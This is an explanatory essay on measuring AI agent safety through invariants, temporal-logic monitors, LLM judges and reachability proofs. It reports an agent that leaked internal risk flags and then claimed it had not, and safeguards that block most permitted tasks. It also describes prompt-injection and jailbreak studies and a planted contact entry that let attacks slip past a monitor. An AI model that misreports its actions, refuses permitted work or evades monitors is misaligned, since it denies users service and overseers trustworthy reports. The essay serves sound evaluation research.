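# Evaluating AI safety as invariant violations rather than average scores

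## What an average score measures and what an invariant measures

Invariant-based safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can break a condition that must never fail, such as "no refund exceeds what the customer paid", and asks how it could do so and with what probability. More commonly, evaluators give the system a set of tasks and report an average score, the share of tasks on which it behaved well. Computer scientists developed the theory of invariants in the 1970s and 1980s to prove programs correct. Engineers who test cyber-physical systems (aircraft, cars and other physical processes controlled by software) built search and probability methods on that theory. Researchers now apply both the theory and these methods to language model agents.

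A language model writes text one token, or small piece of text, at a time, drawing each from probabilities that it computes. An agent is a language model that acts in several steps. It calls tools, which are programs that might search a database, send an e-mail or issue a payment, and reads their results before choosing the next call. A run, or trajectory, is the full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and states from the start of a task to its end. A state is the condition of everything relevant at one moment, including the contents of the database, the messages already sent and the model's current input. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. The guide also notes that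 a test of an agent always tests the model together with the harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls.

### The average

Suppose an evaluator has $T$ tasks and runs the agent $K$ times on each. Let $y_{t,k}$ be 1 if run $k$ of task $t$ was safe and 0 if it was not. The average safety score is

$$S = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_{t,k}.$$

Many published measures take this form. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing applications built on language models, scores safety as the proportion of tested prompts that get a safe response, and warns that a perfect score does not imply zero risk. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) uses a Safe Success Rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly while its whole plan satisfies a stated safety property.

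Other scores also average within a single run. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports a Safety Adherence Rate, which adds up penalties for violations within each of several channels, caps each total, and averages what remains across the channels. Once a channel reaches its cap, further violations there don't lower the score, and channels without violations partly offset a bad one. The study also counts the runs that complete the task and pass every safety check, so a run with even one known violation is excluded.

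An average score can hide severe violations even when it weights violations by severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on two agent benchmarks and leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, because violations are a "tail phenomenon" that averaging with other qualities would obscure. Its separate safety score is still an average, though. The score is one minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, where a low-severity violation weighs 0.25 and a high-severity one weighs 1. An agent with low-severity violations on 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent with high-severity violations on 1% of tasks. Treating the two agents as equal may be acceptable where harms add up and a decision depends on expected harm, but the score is of little use to someone who cannot tolerate any severe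 violation.

### The invariant

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, called a condition invariant if it is always true while the program executes. In his example, one process puts messages into a buffer that holds at most $b$ messages, and another takes them out. The invariant is $0 \le n \le b$, where $n$ is the number of messages in the buffer, which means the first process never writes to a full buffer and the second never reads from an empty one. Lamport wanted a proof because two processes can interleave their steps in far too many orders to test. An agent is difficult to test for the same reason, because there are far too many possible sequences of tokens and tool results.

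The refund rule has the same form as the buffer rule. It is true in a state if no order has refunds adding up to more than the customer paid for it, and it is an invariant of the agent if it is true in every state of every run. The states in which it is false make up the unsafe set, $U$. The violation probability is the chance that one run, under stated conditions $x$, enters that set at least once:

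$$p(x) = \Pr(\text{some state of the run lies in } U \mid x).$$

The conditions include the task, the model, the harness, the tools and the sampling settings. Change any of them and $p(x)$ may change too.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes the two kinds of claim precisely by comparing two promises about a computer service. One can check the promise "The mean response time in each execution is less than 1 second" on each execution separately. One can't check "The mean response time over all executions is less than 1 second" that way, because whether a slow execution is acceptable depends on how fast all the others were. An average safety score is a promise of the second kind, so no single run can break it, however bad the run is, whereas a single run can break an invariant.

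The violation probability falls between an average score and an invariant. It describes the whole population of runs, and it is the mean of a quantity that equals 1 for a run that enters the unsafe set and 0 for any other run. The share of safe runs can therefore estimate it well, provided that the check covers the whole run, gives no partial credit, and keeps apart conditions that matter separately.

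### Safety and liveness

Lamport's paper also introduced the distinction between safety and liveness properties, which determines what a test can show. A safety property, such as an invariant, states that something will not happen, while a liveness property states that something must happen, for instance that the program eventually finishes.

Alpern and Schneider gave the division its standard mathematical form in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops, and a property as a set of such sequences. $P$ is a safety property if every execution $\sigma$ outside $P$ has some point $i$ such that following its first $i$ states with any continuation $\beta$ gives an execution that is also outside $P$.

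$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

A property $P$ is a liveness property if every finite sequence $\alpha$ has some continuation that puts the whole execution in $P$.

$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

Alpern and Schneider call the bad event "irremediable", meaning that no later step can undo the violation, even if it repairs the damage. An agent that refunds 500 dollars on a 50-dollar order and reverses the payment a minute later may have done no lasting damage, but it has still violated the invariant. If reversible errors are acceptable, whoever writes the invariant has to include that in the condition.

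A finite record is enough to show that a run violated a safety property, which is useful for testing. The evaluator can stop the run at the step where the violation occurs, save the record and show it to others. But no finite record can refute "the agent eventually answers the customer", because the answer might come at the next step. Evaluators avoid this problem by setting a deadline. "The agent answers within 100 steps" is a safety property, and the agent violates it if it hasn't answered by the end of step 100.

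Some safety properties concern the order of events, and these can be written as invariants if the state records the relevant past events. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system may not write to the network after it has read a file. A network write is wrong only if a file read came before it, so the rule becomes a condition on each step once the state includes whether the system has read a file. Engineers usually write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time.

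Invariants have a weakness too, because a system can satisfy some of them by doing nothing. Lamport's *Session 9 Liveness*, part of an online tutorial, gives the example of mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes may never be in their critical sections at once. An algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section satisfies this rule. Similarly, an agent that refuses all work never issues an excessive refund. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A sensible specification for an agent needs both parts, so it should require that the agent never refund too much (safety) and that it issue the refunds that are due (liveness). These requirements can be hard to meet together. In one study of agents handling customer transactions, reviewed by Dantas and colleagues, a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions,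 but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents each behave safely on 99% of their runs across a benchmark of 1,000 tasks. Agent A violates the invariant on 1% of its runs of every task, while Agent B violates it on every run of ten tasks and never on the other 990.

If each agent runs one task 100 times, A has a 99% chance of avoiding a violation on each run. Assuming the runs are independent, its chance of avoiding a violation on all of them is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so it has about a 63% chance of at least one violation. B's chance of at least one is either 100% or zero, depending on the task.

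| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of safe runs | 99% | 99% |
| Violation probability on one task | 1% on every task | 100% on ten tasks, 0% on the rest |
| Chance of a violation in 100 runs of one task | 63% | 100% or 0% |
| Tasks with at least one violation after 100 runs of each | about 634 | 10 |

An operator can make agent B safe by withholding ten tasks, if someone identifies them, but no such set of tasks exists for agent A. An attacker who can choose the task would much prefer B. If users draw a task at random for each run, the two agents are equally dangerous, with a 1% chance of violation each time.

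Running each task once cannot distinguish the two agents, since each will show roughly ten violations in 1,000 runs. Repeating the flagged tasks can, because B will fail all ten again, while A will most likely fail none. A summary statistic may still make this large difference in behaviour look small. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by computing $(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$ from each task's success rate $\hat p_t$ and averaging over tasks. If "safe" counts as success, the long-run value is 1.00 for B and 0.96 for A.

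Real models seem to mix the two patterns. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gave four models about 225 prompts and sampled repeated answers to each. These were single answers, not agent runs, and the failures included incoherent text as well as harmful content. With three answers per prompt, the weakest model failed on about 32% of answers. If those failures had been spread evenly across prompts, as with agent A, only about a third of the prompts would have had no failures. Roughly two thirds had none, which is close to the pattern of agent B. Sampling up to 100 answers per prompt then exposed occasional failures on prompts that had looked safe, and models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two in failure probability. Broadwater also reports that the estimated failure probability rises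 with the number of samples. This is harder to accept, because a larger sample raises the chance of seeing at least one failure but doesn't change the expected share of failures among independent answers.

The calculation for agent A works for any violation probability $p$ and any number $n$ of independent runs. One run is clean with probability $1-p$, all $n$ are clean with probability $(1-p)^n$, and so

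$$\Pr(\text{at least one violation in } n \text{ runs}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 runs, this exposure formula gives 63% again, because when $p$ is small the result is close to $1-e^{-np}$, and $np$, the expected number of violating runs, equals 1 in both cases. To keep the chance of any violation in 10,000 runs below 1%, an operator would need $p$ to be about one in a million. Anthropic applies the same arithmetic to successes, noting that an agent that succeeds on 75% of trials succeeds on three in a row only about 42% of the time.

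The formula assumes that runs are independent, but runs that share a task, a poisoned document or a faulty tool tend to fail together. Using the average $p$ then overstates the chance of seeing any violation and doesn't show how many will occur together. B is the extreme case. If one of its tasks is chosen at random and run 100 times, the chance of any violation is 1%, not the 63% the formula gives, but if one run is a violation, all 100 are.

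### Three readings of "worst case"

People often say that an invariant concerns the worst case, which can mean the worst input, the worst result of the model's random choices, or the worst moment within a run. A claim that doesn't specify which of these it means is hard to check.

The worst case over inputs is the largest value of $p(x)$ among all permitted conditions, which is 1% for agent A and 100% for agent B. Inputs include the user's request and anything else the agent reads, such as web pages and e-mails, which may come from someone who wants the agent to fail. The benchmark average is instead the mean of $p(x)$ over whatever tasks the benchmark's designers happened to collect.

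If an invariant covers the model's random choices, it holds for a fixed input only when no possible sequence of sampled tokens leads to the unsafe set. Under ordinary sampling, a language model gives every token some probability above zero, so almost any tool call can occur, however rarely. Nearly every agent therefore fails the test unless something outside the model stops the call, such as a payment program that rejects refunds above the purchase price. This standard suits claims about the harness but is nearly useless for comparing models, because that requires knowing how likely the unsafe calls are.

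An invariant must hold in every state of a run, so the worst case over time is the run's worst state. If an agent issues an excess refund and then reverses it, a check of every state catches the violation, but a check of only the final database misses it. An invariant doesn't specify which inputs are covered or whether they are chosen at random or by an adversary, so a violation probability means little until its author states both.

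### Four questions about an invariant

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a test as a function. Disturbances go in, for example gusts of wind or the movements of a pedestrian, each sequence with its own likelihood, and a sequence of states comes out. The system itself stays fixed. For a language model agent the sampled tokens have to count among the disturbances, along with users' messages and tool results, because the same input can produce different runs. One can then ask four things:

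- Can a violation be ruled out, so that no permitted disturbance leads to the unsafe set?
- Can a violation be found? The search for one is called falsification.
- Which violation is likeliest, given a model of how probable the disturbances are?
- How probable is any violation at all?

The last three are the tasks that Corso and colleagues survey. They leave out the first, formal verification, because it needs a mathematical model of the system that is simple enough to reason about. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the survey, covers both falsification and failure probability, and formal methods for computing which states a system can reach.

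Answering one question often helps little with the next. A proof that no violation is possible answers all four, to the extent that its model of the system is accurate. A single violating run refutes the invariant but gives almost no information about how often violations occur, particularly if the search was designed to find them. A search that finds no violation is weaker evidence still, because the search may have been poor.

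The probability of the most likely violation can also be misleading when the system produces text. In a driving simulator, one typical near-collision may account for most of the danger, but an agent can word the same harmful e-mail in a million ways. If each wording has a probability of one in a billion, the most likely violation looks negligible, even though the agent sends some version of that e-mail once in a thousand runs.

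## Writing the invariant and the check that detects a violation

From here on, the example is a customer-service agent for an online shop. Its tools let it read customer records, send e-mail, issue refunds and delete records, and a human supervisor can approve an action during the run. The shop wants three invariants to hold:

- Refunds to one customer never total more than 500 dollars without approval (the refund limit).
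- No customer's record goes to anyone else (the record rule).
- No deletion comes before approval (the deletion rule).

A person would understand these sentences, but they are too ambiguous for a program to check. The refund total could cover one run or the customer's whole history. If it covers one run, the agent can pay out 400 dollars in each of two runs without a violation, so a shop that cares about the history must start the count from the past refunds in its payment ledger. It is also unclear whether "anyone else" includes a colleague in technical support, and whether approval to delete one record covers the next one. The versions below count refunds within one run, treat staff as other people, and require a separate approval for each customer or record.

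### Temporal logic over finite runs

A formula in temporal logic combines atoms, which are true or false at each step, with operators that refer to other steps. Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic in 1977 for infinite executions, and De Giacomo and Vardi adapted it to finite runs in 2013. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) compactly sets out their version, in which a run of $n$ steps is a sequence $\pi_0\pi_1\cdots\pi_{n-1}$, where $\pi_i$ is the set of atoms true at step $i$. The basic operators are "next" and "until", and "eventually" and "always" are defined from them. Many monitors add "once", which refers to past steps.

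| Formula | True at step $i$ if |
|---|---|
| $\mathrm{X}\,\varphi$ (next) | there is a step $i+1$, and $\varphi$ is true there |
| $\varphi\,\mathrm{U}\,\psi$ (until) | $\psi$ is true at step $i$ or some later step, and $\varphi$ is true at every step from $i$ up to that one |
| $\mathrm{F}\,\varphi$ (eventually) | $\varphi$ is true at step $i$ or some later step |
| $\mathrm{G}\,\varphi$ (always) | $\varphi$ is true at step $i$ and every later step |
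| $\mathrm{O}\,\varphi$ (once) | $\varphi$ is true at step $i$ or some earlier step |

Temporal operators need care at the end of a run. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) points out that "next" requires a next step to exist. $\mathrm{X}\,\varphi$ is therefore false at the last step whatever $\varphi$ is, and no finite run can satisfy $\mathrm{G}\,\mathrm{X}\,\varphi$. The "weak next" operator avoids this because it is always true at the last step. On a finite run, "eventually" means "before the run ends", so a finished run shows whether the agent eventually answered.

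The three invariants need five atoms. Let $\text{over}_c$ be true when the agent's refunds to customer $c$ total more than 500 dollars so far, and let $\text{approve}_c$ be true at the step where the supervisor lifts the limit for that customer. Let $\text{leak}$ be true when the agent sends data from one customer's record to an address that is not that customer's. Finally, $\text{delete}_d$ and $\text{approve}_d$ mark the deletion of record $d$ and the supervisor's approval of it. Then, for every customer $c$ and record $d$:

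$$\mathrm{G}(\text{over}_c \rightarrow \mathrm{O}\,\text{approve}_c)$$

$$\mathrm{G}\,\neg\text{leak}$$

$$\mathrm{G}(\text{delete}_d \rightarrow \mathrm{O}\,\text{approve}_d)$$

The last formula means that at every step, if the agent deletes record $d$, the supervisor has already approved it. The same rule without "once" is

$$(\neg\text{delete}_d\;\mathrm{U}\;\text{approve}_d)\;\lor\;\mathrm{G}\,\neg\text{delete}_d .$$

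The formula needs both its second half and its subscripts, though either is easy to leave out. The first half alone, "no deletion until approval", requires the approval to arrive at some point, so the check would report a violation in every run where nobody wanted to delete anything. If the subscripts are missing, one approval permits the agent to delete every record in the shop.

Language models often make such mistakes when translating. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues review, only 24.8% to 34.2% of model translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) use a language model to draft their formulas, but they restrict it to templates and translate each formula back into ordinary language for a person to review.

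### How a monitor reads a run

A monitor is a program that reads a run and reports whether it broke a formally written condition. Every formula of this logic has an equivalent finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one step at a time and moves from state to state. The automaton for the deletion rule has three:

| Current state | After approval of record $d$ | After deletion of record $d$ | After any other step |
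|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Violated | Waiting |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The automaton starts in Waiting, and a run satisfies the rule if it ends in Waiting or Approved. The monitor keeps one copy of the automaton for each record. Suppose the agent reads records 17 and 18, the supervisor approves the deletion of 17, and the agent deletes 18. The copy for record 17 ends in Approved. The copy for record 18 moves from Waiting to Violated and stays there, even if the supervisor approves the deletion later.

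In the worst case the automaton's size grows double-exponentially with the length of the formula, though *DeepDFA* (2026) notes that it is often quite small in practice. The refund limit poses a different problem, since a fixed set of states cannot hold an arbitrary sum of money. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo keep such totals in a counter outside the automaton, which receives only a true-or-false value. If the agent made three 200-dollar refunds to one customer, each would pass a limit on single refunds. But the third would raise the counter from 400 to 600 and make $\text{over}_c$ true, and without an approval the automaton would move to Violated.

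A violation of these invariants is final, but a rule that requires a later response can be unmet partway through a run and still be satisfied by the end. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) gives the formula $\mathrm{G}(a \rightarrow \mathrm{X}\,\mathrm{F}\,b)$, which requires some $b$ after every $a$. If $a$ is a refund and $b$ a confirmation e-mail, the automaton enters a pending state after each refund, and the run fails only if it ends in that state. A monitor that checks unfinished runs therefore has to distinguish "violated" from "not yet satisfied".

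The same automaton can check a recorded run or block a tool call before it executes. It returns only yes or no, so a refund total of 499 dollars passes just as a total of zero does. Some logics also return a robustness value, a signed number that shows by how much a run satisfies or violates the invariant.

### Checking what the agent did

An automaton is only as reliable as its atoms, so where possible, evaluators compute them from tool calls and the environment's state rather than from the agent's reports. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tests office agents this way. Each scenario defines an unsafe state of a file, such as a deployment policy whose human-approval field is set to "false". A program compares the file before and after the agent's turn. A language model gives a verdict only if the file changed and the program's rule is inconclusive, and it is shown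 both versions of the file but not the agent's account.

The agent's account of its own actions can be badly wrong. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) ran a refund agent much like the one in this example for the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. In one run the agent noted that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags, listed them in its reply to the customer, and then reported that it had not revealed them.

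Checking only the outcome also misses violations. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmful requests with and without a set of harmless reusable instructions. With the instructions, 50 runs that had previously been safe included an unsafe action. In 24 of those 50, the agent never achieved the harmful goal, so a test that checks only for completed harm would have counted them as safe.

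A check of every step will also flag violations that hardly matter. Xiao and colleagues replayed runs from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that scores the final state of the database. In 97% to 99% of Claude 3.7's passing runs, the model broke a rule against combining text for the user with a tool call in one turn. With this rule included, the share of tasks that the model completed without a violation in all four attempts was zero. Without it, the share was 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains. Rules like this easily inflate a violation probability, so an invariant should prohibit something that the operator cannot accept.

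### What the record of a run must contain

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct test of such monitors on existing attack data. The researchers fed runs published by others through MonPoly, an existing monitor for a temporal logic that also handles data values and elapsed time, and ran no agents themselves. The AgentDojo benchmark supplied runs in which an attacker had hidden instructions in material that the agent read. The STAC benchmark supplied 483 attack chains, which are sequences of tool calls that look harmless one by one but end in a harmful step.

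The team wrote five general rules in the same form as the deletion rule. Each required earlier approval for one kind of action: destroying data, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or operating a device or changing its settings. At least one rule fired on 71.8% of the STAC chains and on 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks against GPT-4o, but also on 36 of the 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

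The weakness lay in the recordings, not the monitor's logic. A second, independently built monitor and a formally verified version of MonPoly flagged exactly the same 347 STAC chains. But none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, and only 6 of the STAC chains did. If the supervisor never approves anything, $\mathrm{O}\,\text{approve}$ is false at every step, and a rule against risky actions without approval forbids all risky actions. A list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because a banking agent's normal work includes making payments.

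In AgentDojo, the user sends a single message before the agent has proposed anything and never has a chance to approve, so better logging alone would not have helped. Kekatos and colleagues also searched 1,980 runs of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the user keeps replying. In 52.5% of them, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. None of the three attack datasets they examined recorded times, so the team could demonstrate conditions such as "consent less than 24 hours old" only on logs it had written itself.

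More specific rules did better. One of them, close to the record rule, flagged an e-mail only if the recipient had not appeared earlier in a contact field. Compared with the general rule on sending data, it reduced alarms on harmless office runs from 15.2% to 10.9%, but also reduced attack detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. An equivalent rule for payments reduced alarms on harmless runs from 44.0% to 24.0% and attack detection from 79.2% to 70.0%.

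These rules depend on the run's history, and an attacker can write part of that history. When the researchers planted one line that listed the attacker's address like a contact entry, 94% to 99% of the flagged runs passed as harmless. They fixed this without reducing detection by trusting an address only if a lookup made by the agent had returned it. For the shop's record rule, the safest source is the customer's address as it was stored in the database before the run began.

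Exact monitors can also fail because of simple mistakes. An early version of the keyword matching looked for "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval and found it inside the names of tools for Slack, a messaging service.

### When a judge has to decide

Some atoms are hard to check exactly. A program can search an outgoing e-mail for a customer's account number, but it will miss "she has been behind on her payments since March". For these atoms, evaluators use a judge, a language model or classifier that decides whether a run or answer was unsafe. Baek and colleagues prefer to give the judge narrow factual criteria, such as "No API keys were disclosed in any email", rather than a general question about sensitive information.

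Even so, a judge's verdict can depend on the policy's wording. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judges the same agent runs with differently worded versions of one policy, which three annotators had confirmed meant the same thing. They also repeated identical prompts to measure how often each judge contradicted itself, and subtracted that baseline from the results. Beyond the baseline, moving the exceptions to the front of the policy flipped 9.1% of verdicts for DeepSeek-V3.2, 6.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 6.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts flipped only slightly more often than its baseline, but it disagreed with itself 6.8% of the time on identical prompts.

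The judges did respond to the policy's content. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, the four judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. Rewording the policy caused no excess verdict flips in the larger GPT-5.6-sol. Of its flips, 31% were on clear cases with equivalent policies, but its baseline flip rate was 6.3%, so most of these may be ordinary inconsistency. An evaluator comparing two agents should at least use the same policy wording for both and repeat the judgments.

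The choice of judge can matter far more than the wording. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They ran 50 harmful requests on each of three small open models and measured the attack success rate, the share of requests on which an attack obtained a harmful answer. One attack translated each request into four languages with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translated the answers back.

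| Check applied to the translation attack | Successes out of 150 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching: no listed refusal phrase appears | 144 | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | 94 | 62.7% |
| Qwen3 language model with a written rubric | 4 | 2.7% |

This attack ranked first of eight under the keyword check and last under the model judge. For one of the models, the researchers read the answers selected for the classifier and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it. Nobody has validated the Qwen3 judge on this data, so 2.7% may not be the true rate, but 96.0% is clearly wrong as a measure of harmful answers.

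Repeated attempts make it more likely that a judge will raise at least one false alarm. By the exposure formula, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of clean answers, independently each time, has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in 100. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of the 50 plain requests 100 times. Keyword matching found at least one "success" for every request, the Qwen3 judge found one for 50% of them, and an informal reading by hand found one for about 42%.

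### False alarms when violations are rare

Suppose that one run in 10,000 breaks the record rule, and that a judge flags 95% of the runs that break it (its sensitivity) and 1% of those that don't (its false alarm rate). In a million runs there are 100 violations, and the judge flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean runs. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged runs are real violations, which is less than 1%. With $p$ for the true rate, $s$ for the sensitivity and $f$ for the false alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

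$$\Pr(\text{violation}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{sp}{sp+f(1-p)}=\frac{0.000095}{0.000095+0.009999}\approx 0.94\%.$$

The share of flagged runs, about 1.01%, overstates the true violation probability a hundredfold. In principle one can correct for this. If $q$ is the share of flagged runs, then $q = sp + f(1-p)$, and so

$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

The correction needs a very precise value of $f$. Suppose the evaluator uses 1.0%. If the judge's real false alarm rate is 1.1%, the formula returns about 0.12%, twelve times the true violation rate. If it is 0.9%, the result is negative. For even half of the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500, and few judges have a rate close to that.

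The same arithmetic applies to exact monitors, because their rules can flag legitimate behaviour. When Xiao and colleagues replayed runs of 23 models from SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, false alarms occurred in less than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models and in 4.5% for the worst. These rates are good for screening single calls, but too high to support a claim about violations at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

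The judge is still useful as a filter. Reviewers would read 10,094 runs instead of a million and, if they made no mistakes, would find 95 of the 100 violations. If a second judge had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first judge's, about 190 flagged runs would remain, of which 90 would be real violations. Weng and colleagues provide some evidence of independence, since rewording the policy flipped different judges' verdicts on largely different runs. Two language models could still overlook the same paraphrased leak, and reviewing flagged runs cannot recover violations that the first judge missed.

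### The agent that does nothing

An agent that does nothing satisfies all three invariants, so a low violation rate may only mean that the agent is useless. Bisconti and colleagues call such a system safe "only in a trivial sense". To detect it, they include scenarios that contain only harmless requests, and their nine models rejected just 5 of 1,020. When they ran GPT-5.3 in a different harness, its rate of unsafe file changes fell to 3.8%, but it also did less of the harmless work.

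Safeguards can also block permitted tasks while stopping forbidden ones. On SOPBench, Xiao and colleagues measured how often an agent completed permitted tasks and how often forbidden ones were stopped. Adding a second language model to judge each call raised the share of forbidden tasks stopped from 32% to 98%, but cut the completion of permitted tasks from 91% to 24%. Automata that enforced the written procedures also stopped 98% of forbidden tasks, with completion of permitted tasks at 90%, so a safety score alone would not distinguish the two safeguards.

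An agent can also look safe because it fails early. If it never sends the e-mail, it can't leak anything in it. Baek and colleagues therefore mark a safety criterion as not applicable when the agent never reaches the relevant step, exclude it from the safety score, and report how often this happens. For one model, 19.1% of the criteria in one set of tasks were not applicable. The shop should do the same with the deletion rule. If 10,000 runs include one wrongful deletion, the violation probability is 0.01%, but if only 100 of those runs included a request to delete something, the probability among them is 1%.

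So the evaluator has to report task completion, the violation rate, and the share of runs that were both correct and safe. Task completion and the violation rate don't predict each other. In one delivery-tracking scenario, two of the models that Baek and colleagues tested completed every part of the task in every run, but none of those runs met all the safety criteria.

### Harms that no rule covers

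The refund agent that listed internal risk flags to the customer broke none of the shop's three invariants. It refunded nothing, deleted nothing, and sent the customer's data to the customer. The shop can add a rule that internal fields never appear in messages to customers, which a program can check. It's much harder to write a condition on recorded state that detects when an agent gives dangerous advice about a faulty heater or pressures a customer into dropping a fair complaint.

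How much unsafe behavior the rules miss depends heavily on who wrote them and for what. Kekatos and colleagues applied their five general rules to R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The rules fired on only 23.6% of the unsafe records and on 16.3% of the safe ones, which the researchers attribute to harms that exist only in the text, such as misinformation. Xiao and colleagues caught 87.0% of the unsafe records in R-Judge, and 97.0% of their flags were correct. They had derived their rules from R-Judge's own list of risks, and their atoms could match patterns in the text. The gap suggests that rules can cover much more than the five general templates do, at least when someone has already listed the harms, but a new deployment has no such list.

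Missing rules can also matter more than faulty measurement. The automata caught 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs. When Xiao and colleagues supplied perfect values for the most influential atom, the figure rose only to 75.4%, and they attributed the remaining misses to conditions their rules did not cover. For τ²-bench, they wrote 37 rules that a program can check from the names, arguments and order of tool calls, and left out rules that need facts from the database. An evaluator who reports that no run broke a rule should list both the rules checked and the known harms left unchecked, and should have people read a sample of the unflagged runs, because they may notice a harm that nobody thought to write down.

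## Proving that a violation cannot be reached

A proof has to cover every run an agent could take, including those evaluators never see in testing, so engineers reason about sets of states instead of single runs. The reachable set contains every state that some permitted run can enter. An invariant holds if no reachable state is in the unsafe set $U$.

### Computing the reachable set

A water tank, for example, might start with a level between 4 and 6 metres and overflow above 12. Each minute a tenth of the water drains away and a pump adds $w$ metres, where $w$ is anywhere between 0 and 1, so a level of $\ell$ becomes $0.9\ell + w$. Across the infinitely many possible runs, the level is between 3.6 and 6.4 metres after one minute, between 3.24 and 6.76 after two, and between about 2.92 and 7.08 after three.

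*POLAR-Express* (2023) applies this method, called set propagation, to physical systems controlled by a neural network. At each step, the algorithm computes a set that contains every output the network could give for the current states, then a set that contains every state those outputs could lead to. The next step starts from that second set.

These sets are usually larger than the exact reachable sets, because engineers can compute those only in rare special cases, as *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) notes. A set that is too large can still prove safety. If it doesn't overlap the unsafe set, neither does the exact reachable set, which it contains. If it does overlap, the check is inconclusive, since the overlap may consist of states that no run can enter. Disproving safety requires an inner approximation, which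 contains only states that some run can enter.

The excess can also grow from step to step, which *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) calls the wrapping effect. System size is another limit. According to *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025), the computation needed grows polynomially with the number of continuous variables for many set propagation methods, and exponentially for the main alternatives. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly comparison of verification tools for systems with random behaviour. The largest of its established benchmarks has 50 continuous variables and linear dynamics, and the nonlinear ones have at most seven. These systems are much smaller than a language model, which computes thousands of numbers for every token at every layer.

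### Induction and barrier certificates

Propagating sets for three minutes bounds the level only for those three minutes, while induction can prove a bound for every minute. A condition is an inductive invariant if it is true at the start and, whenever it is true before a step, it is also true after that step. The tank starts at 6 metres or less, and a level of at most 10 metres leads to a level of at most $0.9 \times 10 + 1 = 10$ metres after the next step. "The level is at most 10 metres" is therefore an inductive invariant, so the tank never overflows.

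A barrier certificate expresses the same argument as a function. Let $X_0$ be the set of starting states and let $f(s,w)$ be the state that follows $s$ when the input is $w$. The function $B$ is a barrier certificate if

$$B(s) \le 0 \;\text{ for all } s \in X_0, \qquad B(s) > 0 \;\text{ for all } s \in U,$$

$$B(s) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(f(s,w)) \le 0 \;\text{ for all } s \text{ and all } w.$$

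For the tank, $B = \ell - 10$ works. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) gives a slightly more general version with separate thresholds. In continuous time there is no next step, so *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) requires $B$ to be falling wherever it equals zero, which stops any run from crossing the boundary. There is no need to compute the reachable set, because the states with $B \le 0$ contain it.

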